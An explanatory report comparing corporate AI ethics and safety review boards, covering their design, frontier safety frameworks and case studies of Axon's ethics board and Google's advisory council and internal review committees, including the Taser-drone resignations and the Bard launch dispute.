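# AI ethics and safety review boards compared: how often they meet, what they object to, and whether companies respond

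## What AI review boards are and what can be compared

An AI review board is a standing group that examines a company's AI products or models for ethical or safety problems. Companies call these groups ethics boards, safety committees, advisory councils or trusts, but the names don't reliably indicate what powers the groups have. Some are made up of outside academics who meet a few times a year and offer an opinion. Others are made up of executives who approve releases, or company directors who can overrule the chief executive. They review particular uses and customers, such as the sale of face recognition to a police force, and new models, which are the trained systems behind products such as chatbots.

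AI review boards do most of their work in private. Outsiders can sometimes find out how often a board meets, what it has objected to and what the company did next, and any comparison between companies has to start from those three facts.

### Why developers set up review bodies

Much of the harm that AI can do comes from accidents with a particular system or from its misuse, and a company can best prevent either before it releases the system. However, the executives who decide on a release usually also want the revenue from it. The board of directors is supposed to keep them in check, but as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier pointed out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. They therefore need an independent ally inside the company, and a review body can be one.

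Ownership adds to the pressure, because venture investors in a start-up commonly take seats on its board of directors and so have a say in who runs the firm and what direction it takes. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) traced the unusual legal forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to worries about AI safety. They thought those forms were full of conflicts and proposed that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee of directors.

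Public promises, and later laws, have added another reason. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish protocols for severe risks, and that four more joined later. Most people now call such a protocol a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which model capabilities require which tests, safeguards and approvals. California requires large developers to have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer there can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework.

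European rules are more specific about who does the reviewing. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories commit to having a committee of directors or an independent body oversee severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices, presents this provision alongside related rules in California, New York and Illinois. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

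Companies may also set up boards to improve their image. Schuett and colleagues mention "ethics washing", the use of ethical principles as a publicity tool, and note that a company may appoint celebrities to a board for the glamour. A firm can want both scrutiny and good press, and an outsider can't tell which it wanted more just from the fact that it has a board.

### Four kinds of review body

| Kind | Who sits on it | Whom it answers to | What it can stop |
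| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory panel | Often outsiders, such as academics and lawyers | Usually the executives who appointed it | Nothing; it can advise but cannot decide |
| Management committee | Executives or staff | The company's leadership | A product or release, if leadership gives it that power and does not overrule it |
| Board committee | Members of the board of directors | The full board | Management decisions, within the powers that the board gives it |
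| Oversight trust | Trustees of a separate legal entity | The trust's own purpose and rules | Often no single release; it works through powers such as electing directors |

Companies often have more than one review board. The software maker SAP, for instance, has both an external ethics advisory panel and an internal ethics committee. *SCOR* (2025), a proposed framework for responsible AI, recommends this arrangement because outsiders make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own work.

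Some AI review boards are management committees, despite their names. The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, consists of the general counsel and three executives in charge of responsible AI and technology risk, with no seat reserved for an outsider or a director. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also a management committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it consists of company leaders, who recommend safeguards for a new model. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of directors oversees the decision. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose directors form that committee, describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

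Board committees have more power than other internal review bodies because directors can dismiss executives. They have also been uncommon. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. One of the three earned only partial credit because it involved its directors without designating a committee.

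Oversight trusts are even rarer. Among the twelve, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was the only clear example of an oversight body beyond the directors. A trust that elects directors has considerable power to change who makes decisions over the coming years, but that power is hard to use against a release planned for next week.

### Ethics review and safety review

The term "AI review" covers two different activities. The older ethics boards mostly review products and customers. Their members typically include ethicists, lawyers, social scientists, data scientists and business managers, according to *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), and their tasks range from writing principles to reviewing projects and investigating complaints. They consider whether a tool is acceptable for a particular purpose, such as whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly or whether a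 police force should have a certain kind of camera. A large company may face many such questions in a month.

Safety review takes place before anyone has decided on all of a new model's uses. Staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or automate AI research, and compare the results with capability thresholds set in advance. If the model crosses a threshold, they describe the safeguards they plan to use, and a person or group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. A developer may do this only a few times a year, and each review can delay a flagship product.

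Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now have some form of safety review. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve described arrangements for accountability, but only nine stated conditions under which they would halt a deployment. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve companies' protocols for deciding whether to go ahead or stop, and ten scored 50% or higher.

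A company can have a review process without a standing review body. Stelling and colleagues, who scored purely advisory groups separately, found a dedicated management-level risk committee only at G42. Elsewhere, one or two named people often decide. At Cohere, for example, the chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine developers it assessed had published frameworks by June 2026. Two of those frameworks, Google DeepMind's and xAI's, did not identify who makes the release decision. The other four developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had published none. They may well review their models internally, but there is no public document to check.

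A company can also document the first kind of review without documenting the second. IBM has summarised its AI governance practices but has not published a framework for severe risks, according to METR's index of such frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The same number of objections would therefore mean something different at a firm that reviews customer contracts than at one that reviews three models a year.

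### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers most of the groups above. They describe five choices a company faces when it creates one. They drew their conclusions from a handful of existing boards and from general corporate practice, without measuring any effects, so the conclusions are best read as informed expectations.

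The first design choice is the board's purpose. It could advise the directors, oversee model releases and research publications, help to assess risks, check the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles or protect whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points at which to intervene. Advising the directors achieves little unless they have the expertise and the will to act on the advice. Helping with risk assessments can backfire because other teams may look less carefully for risks if they think the board is doing so. This is a problem when the board has time only for a quick check.

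Boards also differ in legal structure. An external board is a separate entity whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding, though the company can still disobey and accept the contractual penalty. Its members are freer to put the public's interest ahead of the company's, but they learn about developments later. Employees on an internal board hear more and understand the company better, but senior management can dissolve the board at will, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have little protection. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong external board because it would limit their freedom.

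Membership matters most at the start. Google's outside advisory council of 2019 lasted about a week after its announcement, amid protests over who was on it. Later appointments affect the board's independence, because a company that fills every vacancy can gradually steer the board, which is harder to do if the board chooses its own new members. For the same reason, no one should be able to remove a member as punishment for a substantive decision. Members' available time matters too, since someone who gives an hour or two a week can comment on a policy but can hardly work through a complicated assessment of a new model.

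A board's decision rules can determine the outcome. If the required majority or the quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid vote) is too high, the board will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board cannot react to an emergency that the company would rather keep quiet. A board with binding powers also needs a rule on overrides, meaning decisions by management to go ahead despite an objection or without a required review. The rule could let the company's directors override the ethics board only by a majority at least as large as the one behind the board's decision.

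Resources are the last of the five. A company that pays for the board directly can use the funding to pressure it, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust funded several years in advance. Information is probably a harder problem than funding. Management can withhold a test result, send it late or bury it in a long document, and a board that hears only from management may never know. The board needs several sources of information, including staff it trusts, and sometimes money for outside experts.

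Schuett and colleagues call a board an additional "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates the work of others. They think it would add little to the review of risk management at a company with a good internal audit department. AI developers may not often have one. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, although a framework records a company's public promises and can omit what it does in private.

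### Meetings, objections and responses

Meeting frequency is the number of times a body formally meets in a given period. A body can meet on a fixed schedule, when an event such as a planned release calls for it, or both. Frequency measures how active a body is, but not how much influence it has. A panel that hears a presentation every month about products already on sale would meet six times as often as a committee that meets twice a year, each time before a major release it has the power to stop, but the panel would have less influence. The count also leaves out work between meetings. Axon's former ethics board, for example, held two official meetings a year, with ad hoc contact in between. Meeting dates are more useful than totals because they show whether the body met before or after a decision.

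An objection is a recorded request by a review body to change, delay, restrict or stop something. Sceptical questions in meetings and general expressions of concern don't count. A body's objection record is what the public knows of its objections, and each entry needs a date, a subject and an outcome. "The committee raised concerns about the model" has none of these. An invented entry with all three is "On 4 March the committee asked the company to remove a feature that copies a person's voice from a short clip, and the company removed it on 20 March." The dates show that the request came before the change, and an outsider knows which feature to look for in the product and can check whether it was removed.

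Such entries are scarce, partly because companies keep records that they don't publish. According to METR, OpenAI has committed to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Signatories of the European code have committed to keeping a record of key risk decisions and showing it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some companies' full records may therefore be much longer than their public ones. An empty public record could mean that the body never objected, that management settled each objection quietly, or that nobody disclosed anything.

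Responsiveness means whether a company changes its conduct after an objection, how quickly it does so, and what reasons it gives. In the invented case above, the company complied in full after sixteen days. If it had refused and explained why, it would still have responded in one sense, and an outsider could have judged the explanation. If a company's review body has never objected, its responsiveness can't be measured, however many meetings the company reports.

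Even a complete entry does not establish whether the review body, management, a government or public pressure caused the outcome. If a regulator had written to the same company about the same voice feature on 10 March, the sixteen days would be weaker evidence of the committee's influence.

### How strong an output is

Review bodies produce different kinds of output, some much easier to ignore than others. The list below ranks these outputs from weakest to strongest. Its examples are invented and all concern one developer that wants to release a voice-copying model on 1 June.

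1. Advice. An advisory panel writes in April that the company should add an audible marker to every artificial voice. The company can file the letter and carry on.
2. Conditions attached to approval. A management committee approves the release provided that customers first prove their identity. The company gets its product on time but has to change it.
3. Delay. The committee holds the release until 22 June so that outside testers can finish their work. The company loses three weeks.
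4. Refusal. A board committee turns down the release altogether. The company has to shelve the model or override the refusal.
5. Public dissent or resignation. Management overrides the refusal and releases the model, and two members resign and publish their reasons.

Resignation is last on this list because it is the strongest signal of disagreement, even though it stops nothing by itself. Management can override a refusal in private with few consequences, but a public resignation shows customers, staff and regulators that the disagreement was serious, and the people who resign give up their positions over it.

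An advisory panel can only give advice or, if the company disregards it, resign and go public. It cannot impose conditions, delay or refusal because it has no power to withhold approval. The threat of a public resignation may be enough to make the company follow the advice, especially if employees might also leave and would be hard to replace. But members can resign only once, and afterwards they no longer see what the company is planning.

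## Axon's ethics board: advice followed in 2019, overridden in 2022

Axon, an Arizona company, makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that most US police forces issue, and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. It doesn't develop frontier models, so its ethics board did the older kind of review, which covers products and their uses. The board is useful for comparison because its members, all from outside the company, put their requests in writing. Between 2019 and 2022 they published reports and took a vote, and nine of them announced their resignations in a joint public statement. The public can therefore date both the board's objections and Axon's responses, which is rarely possible at the large AI developers.

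### How the board worked

Axon announced the board on 26 April 2018, the day the board first met (Axon, 2018). That day, a coalition of civil rights groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, wrote to the new members urging them to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined, some because they were reluctant to sign the non-disclosure agreements.

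*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's working terms in unusual detail. The board had eleven members by then, with backgrounds in AI, privacy, law, policing and civil liberties. Axon picked the first members, who suggested later ones for the board to ratify. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in all, though some turned down the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law that drafted the board's agendas and reports. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. Direct payment didn't stop members from voting against Axon or resigning, although Schuett and colleagues distrust the practice.

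The board's first three full meetings were in April 2018, October 2018 and April 2019, and typically lasted two days. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended. A subcommittee on face recognition, which included Axon employees, talked by phone between the second and third meetings. Product presentations took up so much of the first two meetings that members had little time to deliberate. After they complained, Axon sent briefings and short videos in advance and began to plan meetings around its development schedule. These changes let members do more without meeting more often.

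The board was advisory, and according to its report, its purpose was "not to formally approve particular products". Axon did promise to let the board discuss, before launch, any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks. Confidentiality rules allowed members to talk about a technology once Axon had made it public, but not if Axon dropped it before then. The public record may therefore leave out some of the board's successes, such as objections that led Axon to drop an unannounced product.

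### Face recognition and other early advice

The board's first public objection was to face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people. Axon was also working on face detection, which only detects whether a face is present, to help police redact footage before releasing it. The board strongly supported redaction software.

In its report of 27 June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to be ethically justifiable on body cameras. The technology performed worse on women, young people and people of colour, and the board thought it would add to existing racial disparities in policing. The board wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across groups before it would reconsider. It also said no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products,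 whether for the cameras or for Axon Evidence, the company's online storage system for police evidence.

Axon agreed on the day the report came out. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes Smith as saying that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". This commitment is narrower than the board's request because it covers only sales for body cameras and sets no end date or conditions. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* describes a broader promise not to develop face matching products at all, given the state of the technology.

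The same-day response makes Axon look quicker than it was. Its staff had discussed the subject with the board for about a year and must have had a good idea of what was coming. Agreeing also required little change, since Axon had told the board that none of its personnel were working on putting face matching into a product. The civil rights coalition had made much the same demand fourteen months earlier, so the board wasn't the only source of pressure. But Smith gave some direct evidence that the board mattered in an interview for WIRED's *Taser maker won't use facial recognition bodycams*, saying that without it Axon "may have moved forward before we really understood what could go wrong". As chief executive, he had reasons to praise a board that he set up, but he was also admitting that the company might have made a mistake.

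The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* describes two cases from 2020 that are better tests because Axon was already building the products. One product was Fleet 3, an in-car camera system that reads licence plates. After a series of meetings, Axon adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations for it. The other was a tool that let members of the public capture social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, and Axon disconnected the tool from Axon Citizen, its platform for collecting evidence from the public.

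Even before 2022, Axon did not always follow the board's advice. The members who later resigned wrote that Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions", but they did not list those occasions. The known cases from that period therefore probably make Axon look more responsive than it was.

### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the former members' account of what followed. The board spent more than a year on the proposal and narrowed it to the use that members found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could let them use the Taser, which is less deadly, without getting close to the person.

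The members then designed a pilot programme around that use. A human would have to make each decision to fire, and the Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Police forces would need approval from their legislature, and Axon would have to be able to disable the weapon if a customer misused it. The board settled these terms before it voted on whether Axon should run the pilot, and members voted on the assumption that the company would adopt every safeguard.

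The board voted eight to four against. The four in favour pointed out that US police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities. The eight also took the possible benefit seriously, so the disagreement was mostly about whether police forces would follow the rules. The United States has some 18,000 forces of very uneven quality, and the majority thought many did not enforce the policies they already had. Vetting customers would not solve this, because officers dismissed by one force often find work at another. One study found that an average of just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working for Florida police agencies in any given year.

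Members had also asked whether Tasers increase the use of force overall, and Axon agreed to pay for a literature review. The reviewer found only three studies that addressed cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, police used force 10% more often after receiving Tasers, and their use of firearms did not fall. However, incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.

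The dispute then moved quickly.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 13 May | The board votes 8–4 against a pilot | |
| 24 May | A gunman kills 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas | About 11 |
| 2 June | Axon announces that it is developing Taser drones | 9 |
| 6 June | Nine of the twelve board members resign | 4 |
| 6 June | Axon pauses the project | 0 |

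The date of the vote is an estimate. Friedman and colleagues place it less than three weeks before Axon's announcement. In that announcement, reprinted by UAS Vision, Axon said the board's review came before the mass shooting in Buffalo, which took place on 14 May.

Axon's announcement was very different from the pilot programme. Fortune (2022) described Smith's concept as installing drones in school ceilings, inside housings similar to smoke detectors. If a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained pilot would fly one remotely. The plan also relied on networks of surveillance cameras, which the board had warned Axon against for years. Board members had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated the idea. Many of them thought it impractical, partly because mass shooters often wear body armour, which can block a Taser.

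Axon told the board about the announcement shortly before making it, and went ahead even though members pleaded with the company to hold back. The board had no power to prevent this, and Axon was entitled to reject its vote on the pilot. The more serious problem was that Axon had promised to consult the board on risky new technology, then announced a use the board had never reviewed.

Eight members had voted against the pilot, but nine resigned, so at least one person who had supported a limited trial also left. This suggests how much the broken promise mattered. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only", but had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

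Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, he acknowledged that Axon's eagerness to prevent mass shootings had "led us to move quickly", and said that the delivery date he had mentioned was not a real launch timeline. He also called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman disagreed, telling Fronteras Desk (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*) that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so no emergency justified "jumping over the head of the board". Smith's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his post of 2 June, in which he called for a public discussion but opened by saying that Axon was "officially beginning development".

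The vote had not stopped Axon, which paused the project only once the dispute was public. This timing doesn't prove that the resignations caused the pause, since Gizmodo reported that members of the public, civil liberties groups and privacy advocates were also protesting in those four days. The resignations probably added a good deal to that pressure, which fits their place at the top of the ranking of outputs.

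One likely reason Axon accepted the board's advice in 2019 but not in 2022 is that it had less to give up in 2019. Nobody at Axon was building a face matching product, whereas the chief executive was personally promoting the drone. The full board also agreed to the 2019 report, and a unanimous recommendation is harder to set aside than one with four dissenters. Finally, the Uvalde shooting gave Smith a reason to act at once, and the board, which had taken more than a year to consider one narrow use, could not keep up.

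### The successor council and the return to face recognition

The old board disbanded soon after the resignations. On 1 September 2022, 87 days after the resignations, Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in a release carried by TMCnet (2022). Its members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council shares its insights on "a limited number of early stage products per year". The old board couldn't examine every product either. A bigger loss for outsiders is that the council has no known votes or dated objections comparable to the old board's. Axon still cites the council as a guide, most recently in its announcement of a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier ones (Axon, 2026).

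The drone project continued after Axon paused it. In January 2023 the Policing Project (2023) quoted Friedman as saying that Axon was continuing its "push for weaponized drones", and later that year The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company had bought a maker of military drones.

Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, almost six and a half years after agreeing to keep it off its cameras. In a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada, about 50 officers wore cameras that checked faces against watch lists of roughly 7,000 people. The officers saw no matches during their shifts, and staff analysed the results later. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial early-stage research rather than a launch, and argued that the technology had become much more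 accurate and its oversight rules clearer. He wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but did not say whether the council had supported the trial. He also did not mention the old board in his account of the 2019 decision.

The trial does not clearly break Axon's 2019 promise, which applied "at this time", and the old board had expected to revisit the question as the technology improved. But the board had set conditions, and it is doubtful that Axon met them. The board had asked for equal performance across races, yet Axon acknowledged in an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. The board had also wanted public approval in advance. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement and later said the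 police had failed to get approval, as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported.

Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" in principle, but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. "They found an agency willing to go ahead," he said, "and they're just going ahead." He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations so others could see whether the technology had improved since 2019, and he thought elected legislators should decide whether police could use it.

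## Google and DeepMind: the 2019 advisory council and the internal committees

Google set up an outside panel in 2019, a year after Axon did, and closed it before it met. Internal committees of executives and staff have done nearly all of the company's known reviews and have rejected several products and customers. Most public information about these rejections comes from Google itself. DeepMind, the London AI lab Google bought in 2014, has had its own review bodies, but outsiders know less about them.

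### The council that never met

Google published its AI Principles, a charter for how it would develop and use AI, in June 2018. Employees had recently rebelled against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's algorithms to analyse drone footage. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council would consider some of the hardest questions raised by the principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

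The advisory council's members were unpaid. They included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, as well as a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, wrote that at the first meeting members were to spend a whole day "stress testing" a face recognition policy Google had drafted. Bryson estimated that this day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from each member, so the whole job would have taken four days at most.

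Trouble over the membership began within days. Acquisti announced on 30 March that he had declined the invitation (The Register, *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council*, 2019). He didn't think the council was the "right forum" for ethical issues in AI (Galang, *Google's brand new AI ethics council is already falling apart*, 2019). A day or two later, Google employees started a petition to remove James because of her positions on gay and transgender rights and on immigration. Some AI researchers also wanted Google to drop Dyan Gibbens, whose company had worked on US military drones.

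Almost a thousand people had signed by 1 April, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Common Dreams (2019) later put the total at nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019) printed the full statement.

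Staff and public pressure clearly ended the council, although the petition had asked Google only to remove one member. The council never met or raised an objection, so it provides no evidence of how Google would have responded to one.

Critics also objected to the council's design. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected the views of a dozen experts. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, wanted companies to publish their criteria for choosing members and specify a board's purpose. Irina Raicu, director of an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, thought the council needed authority to reject projects. The philosopher Patrick Lin complained that it included only one philosopher.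 Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, added that outsiders could not tell which projects the council would monitor, whom it would report to or which executive would act on its advice.

Some of these faults probably mattered more than others, since Axon's board got results with even fewer meetings and no power to refuse a product. But Axon's board published its own advice, whereas Google's announcement offered only a summary of discussions. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted a proposal from the news site Vox that would have removed much of this difference. The council would make specific recommendations in public, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why.

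Bryson thought the critics had misunderstood the council. She believed Google had wanted blunt people it would never employ to find faults its own staff had missed, and had never meant the council to control the company. She expected the public to be less safe without the council's scrutiny of the face recognition policy. This is a reasonable defence of a panel that only advises, but it depends on Google listening, and the council ended before anyone could see whether Google would.

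### The committees inside Google

Google already had an internal review system when it announced the council. It had founded a central Responsible Innovation team in 2018 with about six full-time employees. By 2021 the team was part of a structure with three tiers, which Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes:

- Product teams have their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety.
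- Dedicated reviewers come next, including the central team and separate committees for areas such as health, hardware and cloud computing.
- The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives, takes the most complex cases and sets policies that affect several product areas.

The committees in this structure are all management committees.

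A review can begin when a team asks for advice or when reviewers pick a project from a running list of research papers and product ideas. The reviewers identify which principles apply, weigh the likely benefits and harms, compare the project with earlier cases and propose changes, such as a test for bias. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, the reviewers then decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the decision might affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it instead.

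Most teams, however, did not have to ask for an ethics review, whereas every project had to undergo a privacy review (Dave, 2024, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*). Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, did not go through the ethics process. Business Insider reported that it was not among the 100 projects Google cited when it announced its new review process.

*At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) describes two committees within Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations. Iced Tea reviews products that Cloud could offer to many customers, and Lemonaid reviews systems that a single customer wants Google to build.

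Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both committees, described their methods in a company blog post, *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020). She wrote that the committees had tried and abandoned checklists, and relied instead on discussion and a growing body of "case law". They reviewed custom deals well before anyone signed a contract. If Google refuses a deal at that stage, it loses a possible sale but does not break a promise to a customer or waste months of engineering.

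Accounts of Lemonaid's size differ. Reuters reported in September 2021 that about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers sat on it. Google's update from the same year describes four senior executives who must all agree, and disputed cases go higher up. Perhaps the four made the decisions while a larger group joined the discussion, or perhaps Google changed the committee between the two accounts.

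Google has published counts of its reviews, but it is hard to tell from them how often any committee met. The central team carried out hundreds of reviews in 2022 and more than 500, or about ten a week, in 2023. At that pace, many must have been fairly routine. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that reviewers approved most projects for launch, on the condition that teams applied their suggestions.

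### What the committees turned down

The best-known decisions come from Google's progress reports and from interviews that its managers gave to journalists.

| Date | Body | Subject | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | ATRC, backing a proposal from Cloud's product reviewers | General-purpose face recognition for customers | Not to offer it until Google had worked through technology and policy questions |
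| 2019, reaffirmed in mid-2020 | Iced Tea | A product for judging creditworthiness | Not to build it |
| October 2020 | Lemonaid | A custom lending system for a financial firm | Refused, with a pause on all similar deals |
| 2020 | ATRC | New services that infer emotions | Held back |
| By September 2021 | Iced Tea | 13 additional emotions for an image tool | Blocked |
| 2021 | ATRC | Large language models | Research could continue, but no launch without a full review |
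| By January 2022 | Lemonaid | Detecting stress in callers' voices | Project declined |

The lending case is the best documented. In September 2020 a financial services company proposed that Google Cloud use AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share. After weeks of internal discussion, Lemonaid voted unanimously against the project in October. The committee concluded that a system trained on past lending would learn from past discrimination and could repeat it against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

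Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling, so the committee also decided to skip every deal involving creditworthiness until Google could address the bias. That policy was still in force when Google published its 2021 update.

This entry gives a month, a subject, a reason and an outcome, which is much more detail than most objection records at AI companies contain. The unanimous vote may be less significant than it sounds, because the rule in Google's update requires full agreement for every decision. Google also wrote that the deal committee had turned down "many" of the lending proposals it reviewed, so it may have accepted some before the pause.

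In 2020, the ATRC held back new services for reading emotion, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Iced Tea, a lower committee, applied that ruling and blocked 13 emotions that Cloud had planned to add to its image tool, including embarrassment and contentment. The tool had sorted photos of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015, and the ATRC's argument applied to those four as well. Iced Tea placed them under review in 2021 and considered a replacement that would describe a smile or a frown without interpreting it. When Reuters reported on the case that September, Google had not yet withdrawn the original service.

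In the voice project, a customer wanted to judge the stress of callers to its support centres from their breathing rate and tone of voice. Google declined because it thought the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great. Kahn doesn't give the date of the decision or name the customer.

Some reviews led to a narrower product. After the 2018 decision on face recognition, Cloud spent several years on a tool that recognises only celebrities, and released it once the ATRC approved it. BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, also assessed the tool, giving Google an outside opinion without a standing council. Reviewers of Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, worried about faked images of real people. Google at first blocked the model from generating people, even in internal tests. It relaxed the rule after researchers used 20,000 synthetic faces to check that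 a filter could catch photorealistic ones, but in 2022 it still declined to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

These refusals are good evidence that the committees had power over individual products. Reuters described similar decisions at Microsoft and IBM in the same article, so Google was not unusual. But all the companies chose which cases to talk about, and refusing a product on grounds of fairness makes a company look good. Frey acknowledged that Google did not disclose every decision, citing its privacy commitments, and considered full disclosure unnecessary. Outsiders can't compare the refusals with the cases in which a committee had doubts but let the product go ahead.

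### Bard and the end of the central team

One such case became public through a leak. In March 2023, as Google was preparing to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, two reviewers on the Responsible Innovation team recommended blocking the release because they thought the chatbot could produce false or dangerous statements. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) reported that, according to two people familiar with the process who spoke to *The New York Times*, the team's founder and head, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

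Gennai gave a different account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* reported her statement that the decision had not been hers alone. A Google spokesperson pointed out that observers had recognised the release as cautious.

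The two accounts agree that reviewers had serious concerns and that Google launched Bard anyway. They differ on whether the executives who made the decision saw the recommendation to stop. If they did, they overrode the reviewers, but if Gennai removed it, the objection never reached them, which is arguably a worse failure.

Gennai also told the *Times* that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. That seems to conflict with Google's one-page summary, under which reviewers make that decision in ordinary cases. Bard may not have counted as ordinary, since a chatbot could affect many products and, under the summary, such cases go to senior executives. But even then, reviewers' opinions on whether to launch would seem useful to the executives.

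Google could still argue that it had followed the ATRC's 2021 ruling, because Bard had been reviewed. The company had been careful with LaMDA, an earlier language model, which had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022, but by March 2023 the competition had changed. The lending refusal had kept Google out of a new market, whereas holding back Bard would have left it with nothing to compete against a rival's popular product in a field it had helped create.

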